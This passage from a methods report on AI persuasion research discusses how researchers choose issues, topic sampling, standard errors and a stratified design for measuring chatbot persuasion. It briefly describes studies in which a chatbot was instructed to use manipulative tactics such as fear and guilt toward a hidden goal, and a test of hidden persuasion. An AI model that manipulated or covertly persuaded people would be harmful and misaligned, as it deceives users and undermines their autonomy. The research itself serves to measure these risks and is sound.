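Even when the type of contest is matched, Chen and colleagues object that the participants and experimental settings differed. By 2024, voters had also had four to eight more years to make up their minds about Trump, so an advertisement might have had less effect than in 2016 or 2020, and the chatbots' true advantage could be larger. But the 3.9 points apply only to people who favoured the other candidate. If the advertising figure is an average over all viewers, it includes people who already supported the candidate and could hardly become more supportive, which would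 exaggerate the chatbots' advantage.

The 10-point effects among opposing voters in Canada and Poland need benchmarks from the same countries. Dividing these effects by the effect of American advertisements would bring back the mismatch, since advertisements may also work better in Canada and Poland.

### The topics in developers' own tests

In April 2024, Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* compared five of the company's Claude models with human writers. The researchers chose issues on which few people had settled views, such as content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration, because they expected opinions on polarized issues to be harder to change. They wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each of 28 topics. Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and then rated the claim again.

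Using unfamiliar issues makes sense for comparing models, because larger effects make differences easier to detect. If one model is always 25% more persuasive than another, their effects might be 10 and 8 points on an unfamiliar issue but 2 and 1.6 on an entrenched one. If answers are equally noisy on both issues, detecting the 0.4-point difference would take 25 times as many participants as detecting the 2-point difference.

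Anthropic found that newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class, and that arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then its best model, did not differ detectably from human ones in persuasiveness. Strictly, these findings apply only to single written arguments on issues where opinion is easy to move. Anthropic cited an earlier study in which GPT-3 matched human writers on six controversial issues, including smoking bans and assault weapons. This suggests that the similar results for AI and people did not depend on avoiding controversial issues, though the studies used different models and designs.

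Anthropic's control condition was less suitable. People read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their answers barely changed. But answers about such facts will be steadier than answers about an issue people have never considered, so the control is little help in estimating how much opinions on the 28 topics would have drifted without an argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* adds that Anthropic compared human and AI arguments across all the claims together instead of within each claim, which could bias the result if one side's arguments were more often about easier claims.

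Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 British participants, some of whom talked with a chatbot while others read flashcards. The chatbots were more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, and Gemini 3 Pro did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The account of the experiment does not name the topics, so readers can't tell whether opinions on them were easy enough to change to reveal a difference between the two models.

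*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, with three policies per country listed in an appendix, and choices between two invented investment funds or two invented health supplements. Both versions of the chatbot had the same hidden goal, but one was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other was told not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

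The chatbots' advantage over the cards depended on the subject. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot were better than the cards at strengthening people's opinions and getting them to sign a petition. On finance, both were better at changing people's choice of fund and getting them to invest part of a bonus. On health, the manipulative version was better at reversing people's preferences, but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Neither version was detectably better at getting people to spend their bonus on a supplement.

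These differences may come from the cards rather than the subjects. The health cards, for example, contained invented reviews from focus groups, while the policy cards summarized opinions supposedly taken from Google searches. The health result is still a useful check on the idea that AI's advantage should be greatest where people know least. Nobody could have held a firm view of an invented supplement or already heard the arguments for it. That should make people easier to persuade, but with the cards as well as the chatbot.

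## How researchers build a balanced set of issues

Any average in research on AI persuasion depends partly on which issues the researchers chose. Anthropic left polarized issues out of its 28 topics because it expected opinions on them to be harder to change, while Lin and colleagues studied national elections. Both had good reasons for their choices, but neither set of issues can show how persuasive a chatbot is on political issues in general.

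### Topic sampling

Pollsters who want to know what a country thinks don't interview a few people who seem typical. They define a population and draw people from it at random. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, propose doing the same with the subjects of experiments, which they call topic sampling. It has four steps:

1. Define the population of issues, for example every policy that national pollsters asked about in a given year.
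2. Draw issues from that list at random.
3. Run the same experiment on every issue drawn, and let chance decide whether each participant is in the treatment or the control group.
4. Combine the results in a hierarchical model, which applies partial pooling to the separate issues.

Rainey, Clifford and Leeper (2023), in *Topic Sampling*, write the model as:

opinion of person *i* on issue *j* = α*ⱼ* + δ*ⱼ* × T*ᵢ* + error

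T is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for people in the control group, so α*ⱼ* is the average opinion on issue *j* without the treatment and δ*ⱼ* is the effect of the treatment on that issue. The model assumes that each follows a bell curve across issues. The average of the δs is the typical effect, and their standard deviation measures how much the effect varies between issues. The model also estimates the correlation between α and δ. If a chatbot always argues for the policy, a negative correlation would mean smaller effects on policies that were already popular, as a ceiling effect would produce.

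Clifford and Rainey describe a second estimator that doesn't need the bell curves. It gives an unbiased estimate of the typical effect if the design's assumptions hold, but researchers still need the hierarchical model to describe how effects vary.

Researchers should report how much the effect varies across issues alongside the typical effect, because the typical effect may not match the effect on any real issue. In one simulation by Rainey and colleagues, the true effects took only two values, with an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.72. If the two values were equally common, they would be 1.08 and −0.36, so the treatment would work well on half the issues and backfire on the rest. The model estimated the standard deviation at 0.67, which is close, and the typical effect at 0.31, which would be far from the true effect on every issue.

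The first step, listing the political issues to choose from, is probably the hardest because no official list exists. Researchers could use the policies that pollsters ask about, the bills before a parliament or the subjects people read about in the news, and each source would give a different mix. *Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?* describes an experiment that drew 80 articles about policy proposals at random from the Associated Press, a news agency. Each article had two versions, one that mentioned the parties' positions and one that didn't, and about 8,000 Americans took part. What appears to be the published version, *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025), found that most people barely changed their policy views. A list drawn from the news contains more of the issues journalists cover most, which suits a question about everyday exposure but would leave out many of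 the obscure policies on which a lobbyist might use a chatbot.

### Party cues on 48 policies

Clifford and colleagues tried their method on party cues, which tell people where the parties stand. Some participants read a cue before giving their opinion, for example that Republicans are more likely to favour allowing drug imports from Canada and Democrats are more likely to oppose it. Others gave their opinion without the cue.

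The researchers drew their issues from policy questions in 2016 American polls, held in the Roper database. They searched for words such as "favor", "oppose" and "should", removed questions that asked about the same policy in different words, and drew 48 policies. Of these, 40% appeared again in the archive's 2019 polls. The researchers take this as a sign of considerable stability, but more than half of the policies did not reappear, so a result based on one year's issues may need checking a few years later.

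Random drawing also brought in policies that a researcher looking for good examples of party conflict would probably have skipped. Among participants who saw no cue, Democrats and Republicans differed significantly in the expected direction on 77% of the policies and did not differ significantly on the other 23%, or about 11 policies.

The effect of the cues varied considerably between policies, and the researchers could partly predict how. *The limits and strengths of single topic experiments*, which reanalyses the data, estimates the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.18 scale points. People's answers had a standard deviation of 1.87, so the effects varied by about a tenth as much as opinions did. This variation matters because cues often have small effects, and an experiment on one policy could easily have landed 0.18 points above or below the typical effect. With 48 policies,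 the error from the choice of policies falls to about 0.03 points.

These figures are about party cues and don't show how much a chatbot's effects vary. They do show that researchers can measure the spread with an ordinary survey budget.

### Why two issues are a small sample

Researchers usually think of sample size as the number of people. If they want to generalize beyond the issues they used, the number of issues counts too. With *J* issues drawn at random and *N* participants, half of them in the control group, the standard error of the typical effect is roughly:

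√(variance between issues ÷ *J* + 4 × variance between people ÷ *N*)

Suppose the standard deviation of a chatbot's true effects across issues is 4 points, and the standard deviation of people's changes of opinion is 16 points.

| Issues | Standard error, unlimited participants | Standard error, 2,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
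| 50 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 700 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

An experiment with two issues has an error of at least 2.8 points, however many people take part. With 50 issues, 2,000 participants are enough to reduce the error to 0.9 points. Increasing the number of issues from 50 to 700 with the same number of participants only reduces it to 0.7. Rainey and colleagues recommend using 25 to 50 topics and recruiting 20% to 50% more respondents than a researcher otherwise would.

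Two issues are also too few to show how much effects vary across issues. Suppose the effects on two issues are exactly 10 and 14 points. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average effect across all issues would run from about −13 to 37 points. Researchers rarely report such an interval because they normally calculate the error as if the issues they tested were the only ones that mattered.

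The choice of issues introduces error when a study draws conclusions about political issues in general, but not when its conclusions are only about the issues it tested. A researcher who only wants to know about the minimum wage and college tuition, for example, can avoid this error by studying those two issues.

Adding issues to a persuasion study used to be expensive, since testing campaign advertisements on 50 policies, for example, required at least 50 advertisements. A chatbot needs only a new sentence in its instructions for each issue, so AI experiments can use topic sampling more easily than most earlier research. Participants' time is still a limit, because a person can answer several short questions about different policies but will rarely sit through several nine-minute conversations.

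### The case for experiments on one issue

Most experiments still use one issue or a handful. *The limits and strengths of single topic experiments* defends this practice, but first describes a drawback. Based on figures from the party-cue experiment, if a study tested one randomly chosen topic on 1,000 respondents, its 95% confidence interval would contain the typical effect only 72% of the time, because the interval would be about 55% as wide as it needs to be to contain that effect 95% of the time.

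When a study tests only one issue, a larger sample makes its interval less likely to contain the typical effect across issues. The interval contains that effect 92% of the time with 100 respondents but only 51% of the time with 3,000, because it narrows around the effect for the one issue tested. Large samples are still useful. They give a more precise estimate for that issue, which is better than a vague one as long as nobody mistakes it for an estimate for other issues.

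Researchers often don't choose issues at random, and may pick one where they expect an especially large effect. If the true effect on that issue is one standard deviation above the average across issues, the confidence interval from a study of 1,000 respondents contains the average effect 67% of the time, and nearly all of the misses are too high. If the average effect were really zero, such a study would wrongly suggest a positive average effect about a third of the time, instead of the usual 2.5%.

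The figures could be worse for AI persuasion. If the true spread between issues were 4 points, with the same 16-point variation between people as above, an interval from 1,000 people on one random issue would contain the typical effect 37% of the time. If the spread were 2.6 points, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found between policies, it would do so about half the time.

The defence of single-topic studies is that a well-chosen topic is an efficient way to establish that an effect exists. Detecting an effect of 12 points takes about a ninth as many participants as detecting an effect of 4. Researchers can also avoid topics on which people have already heard the arguments, where a real effect might not show up. If they can reasonably assume that effects on different topics go in the same direction, a clear result on one makes the theory plausible for the others. *The limits and strengths of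 single topic experiments* treats such studies as an important first step, after which money is better spent on more topics than on a larger study of the same one.

There are good reasons to use a single issue in some AI experiments. Universal basic income, for example, suited Velez and colleagues' test of hidden persuasion, because a small effect is informative on an issue so favourable to persuasion. Using a single issue also makes it feasible to compare hundreds of people with strong and weak attitudes who discuss the same question.

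Civil arguments from a chatbot rarely push people away from the position being argued, so it is fairly safe to assume that effects go in the same direction across issues. Few researchers now doubt that chatbots can persuade, but they disagree about whether the effect is closer to 2 points or to 12. Results from one issue, particularly one chosen for its large effect, are of very little use for estimating the size of the effect on others.

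### How Hackenburg and colleagues chose 707 issues

The largest set of issues in AI persuasion research comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. It has two parts, which they built in different ways.

The researchers took ten positions for the opening experiment from polls by YouGov, a British polling company. They wanted a balance of liberal and conservative positions across a range of policy areas, such as health, housing, immigration and national security. They also wanted positions with moderate public support, so that there was room for opinion to change.

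The other 697 began with every issue topic they could collect from YouGov's website, 611 in all. The language model GPT-4o removed topics that were irrelevant to current British politics, topics too specific to Britain to mean much elsewhere, and topics that referred to individual people. That left 384. The researchers then chose 15 areas that they considered central to British politics, such as the economy and jobs. GPT-4o divided each area into six sub-topics, such as public sector pay and strikes, and wrote four positions on each sub-topic, two liberal and two conservative:

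15 areas × 6 sub-topics × 4 positions = 360 positions

The two lists together had 744 entries. The researchers read through them and removed 47 that were irrelevant, unclear, inappropriate or awkwardly worded.

This procedure covers the policy areas well, and one odd example has little effect on an average over hundreds of positions. The left-right balance also helps, because a model that argues better for liberal policies than for conservative ones would otherwise look more or less persuasive depending on the mix. However, the procedure ensures this balance only for the 360 positions written by GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues call the whole set politically balanced but describe no similar step for the scraped topics, which made up just over half of the list before the final check.

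GPT-4o wrote the 360 positions, so they aren't a random sample from a defined population, and the formula for the standard error doesn't strictly apply to them. Every area also gets 24 positions, which is reasonable for a study of AI models but doesn't reflect how much voters talk about each one.

The procedure does not balance attitude strength. A set with equal numbers of liberal and conservative positions could consist entirely of questions that few people have thought about, or entirely of questions that people have argued about for decades. The average effect might be 12 points in the first case and 4 in the second, even though both sets are balanced between left and right.

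Salience has the same problem. The researchers aimed to cover salient areas, but a specific policy within one can still be obscure. Very few people in Britain have an opinion about the salary threshold for a particular visa, even though most have one about immigration.

The filters also removed some of the issues that matter most to this debate. GPT-4o excluded topics that referred to individual people, which ruled out contests between candidates, where the smallest AI effects have appeared. The filter against topics too specific to Britain may have removed bitter disputes, such as the status of Northern Ireland, along with dull ones. The average of 9.4 points therefore covers only policies, and it would be a mistake to expect the same effect in a general election.

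The chatbot also always argued for the position as written, so an unusually large effect could come from the issue or from the side. Chen and colleagues found that, on immigration, effects depended far more on the side than on the issue.

The researchers could fix some of this without collecting new data, because they asked participants how important the issue was to them. With about 68 answers per issue and a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, an issue's average importance would have a standard error of about 3 points. That is precise enough to sort the 697 issues roughly into three groups of nearly 16,000 responses each. If one in twenty responses came from the control group, and changes of opinion again had a standard deviation of 16 points, the persuasive effect in each group would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. Readers would learn more about elections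 and famous disputes from those three effects than from the overall average.

### Letting participants choose the issue

In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues let participants choose the issues. Participants named the policy issue that mattered most to them, or, in half of the conversations, the personal quality they valued most in a candidate. The chatbot then used that issue or quality to argue for Harris or Trump. In Canada, every participant named a policy.

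Having participants discuss an issue they care about is closer to what a campaign would do, since a canvasser who asks what you care about has a reason to talk about it. It also gives each issue the weight that voters give it. But everyone then discusses something important to them, so there is no comparison group discussing an issue that matters less to them.

In the published peer reviews of the study, then called *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one anonymous referee objected that people with clear priorities may hold stronger opinions on those issues, which could produce a ceiling effect, and that a shift from 100 to 98 means little. The referee added that such issues may be closely tied to a party. Trump supporters in the study, for example, concentrated on the economy and immigration. The referee asked the researchers to consider assigning issues at random instead, including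 ones on which people had no strong view but which might still affect their vote.

The researchers replied that the effect had varied substantially by conversation topic, so it might have been even larger if they had assigned a particular one. They added this point to the paper and called for experiments that assign topics at random.

The reviewers Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu still found it unclear why the study used each person's top issue. They pointed out that this choice probably affects persuasion, perhaps in opposite directions depending on whether the chatbot agrees with the participant. In the next round of review, the researchers explained that they had expected the top issue to maximize the effect. They accepted that it might have done the opposite, because people may already be saturated with information about that issue, or thinking about it may have polarized them.

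The researchers chose the design to make the effect as large as possible, but later agreed with a referee that it may have made the effect smaller. Voters may listen more closely to an argument about something that matters to them, which would increase the effect, but they may also have heard the argument before, which would reduce it. The experiment can't show which influence was stronger.

Part of the referee's objection applies less directly than it seems to, because participants chose the subject of the conversation but the researchers measured which candidate they preferred. Someone could have a fixed view on abortion and still change their mind about which candidate would handle it better. The candidate scale did have a ceiling effect, though. According to *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a large share of participants started at 0 or 100, and most of those who favoured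 the chatbot's candidate had little or no room to move further towards that candidate.

The first reply also has a weakness, because the topics with the largest effects were ones that some participants had picked for themselves. People who pick health care may be easier to persuade on any topic than people who pick immigration, so assigning everyone to health care might not reproduce the large effect. The researchers labelled the differences between topics as exploratory, and the topics with the largest effects in one experiment probably came out on top partly by chance.

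Researchers could answer the referee's question with a small change to the design. They could ask all participants for their most important issue, then have half of them discuss it and give each of the others an issue that somebody else had named. Both groups would discuss the same issues in the same proportions and differ only in whether participants had chosen their own issue, so a difference in persuasion between the groups would show the effect of personal importance.

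### A worked design

An experiment could combine the pieces above to show how much AI persuasion varies between issues and why. Suppose a team starts with a list of several hundred policies from recent polls and wants to know how persuasive a chatbot could be across a national campaign.

Before the persuasion experiment, a separate group of people rates how important each policy is to them and how much they support it. The difference in support between parties is the partisan gap. Salience is better measured outside the survey, for example by counting news stories. Each policy needs enough raters to give a precise average. With the roughly 20 raters per topic that Salvi and colleagues used, an average on a scale from 0 to 100 could have a standard error of 5 or 6 points, while 100 raters would reduce it to about 2.5.

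The team then divides the policies into high and low on each of the three measures, which makes eight groups, or strata, and draws six policies at random from each. A simple random draw would probably contain few policies that are famous but not partisan, or partisan but little known, and researchers need these to separate the effect of attention from the effect of party conflict. The full set has 48 policies, so researchers can compare 24 salient policies with 24 less salient ones.

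Researchers randomly assign each participant a policy and one of three conversations. A third of participants hear the chatbot argue for the policy, a third hear it argue against the policy, and a third talk about something unrelated. Researchers can then measure the chatbot's effect in both directions on each issue, so they won't mistake an issue on which one side has better arguments for one on which people are easy to persuade.

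The team also asks participants how important the policy is to them and how certain they are of their opinion. It should ask some days before the conversation, since the questions could make people wary. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* used a two-wave survey to measure importance in advance. Party cues moved people less on issues they had already called important, especially when the cue went against what their party usually stands for. The same design would suit a study of persuasive conversations, though these may not affect people the way party cues do.

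The team can use these answers to compare people who discuss famous policies with equally certain people who discuss obscure ones, and so separate the effect of the issue from the effect of who discusses it.

The results should appear separately for each stratum. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only two kinds of issue turn out to matter. On low-stakes issues the chatbot moves opinion by 12 points, and on entrenched ones by 4. The overall average then depends entirely on the mix:

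| Low-stakes issues | Entrenched issues | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 8.0 |
| 30% | 70% | 6.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 4.8 |

If 80% of the policies on the original list were low-stakes, a simple random draw would give about 10.4 points. That would be the right answer for the list. But voters in a campaign spend most of their attention on a few entrenched disputes, so the team might decide that its target is 30% low-stakes and 70% entrenched. It then reweights the results:

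0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.4 points

The estimates of 10.4 and 6.4 points come from the same chatbot and participants and differ only in the target mix of issues. The team therefore has to state its target and explain where it comes from, for instance the share of news coverage that each kind of issue receives. A reader who prefers another target can redo the calculation only if the paper reports the effect for each stratum. The 8.0 points from an equal draw should not be the headline, because the team chose equal numbers for precision and not to match the mix of issues in politics.

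Equal numbers do make the reweighted estimate more precise. Suppose the team has 24 issues of each kind, with 2,000 participants assigned to each kind, and true effects vary by 3 points among issues of the same kind. The reweighted figure of 6.4 would have a standard error of about 0.6. If the same 48 issues and 4,000 participants were split 80 to 20, reweighting would still give the right answer on average, but the standard error would rise to about 0.8, because most of the weight would fall on the ten entrenched issues.

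Reweighting can only change the proportions of the issues already in the experiment. If the list has no entrenched issues, researchers can't use weights to estimate persuasion on them. Likewise, a team that builds its list from policies but also wants to draw conclusions about candidates has to add contests between candidates as a separate stratum and run the conversations during those contests.
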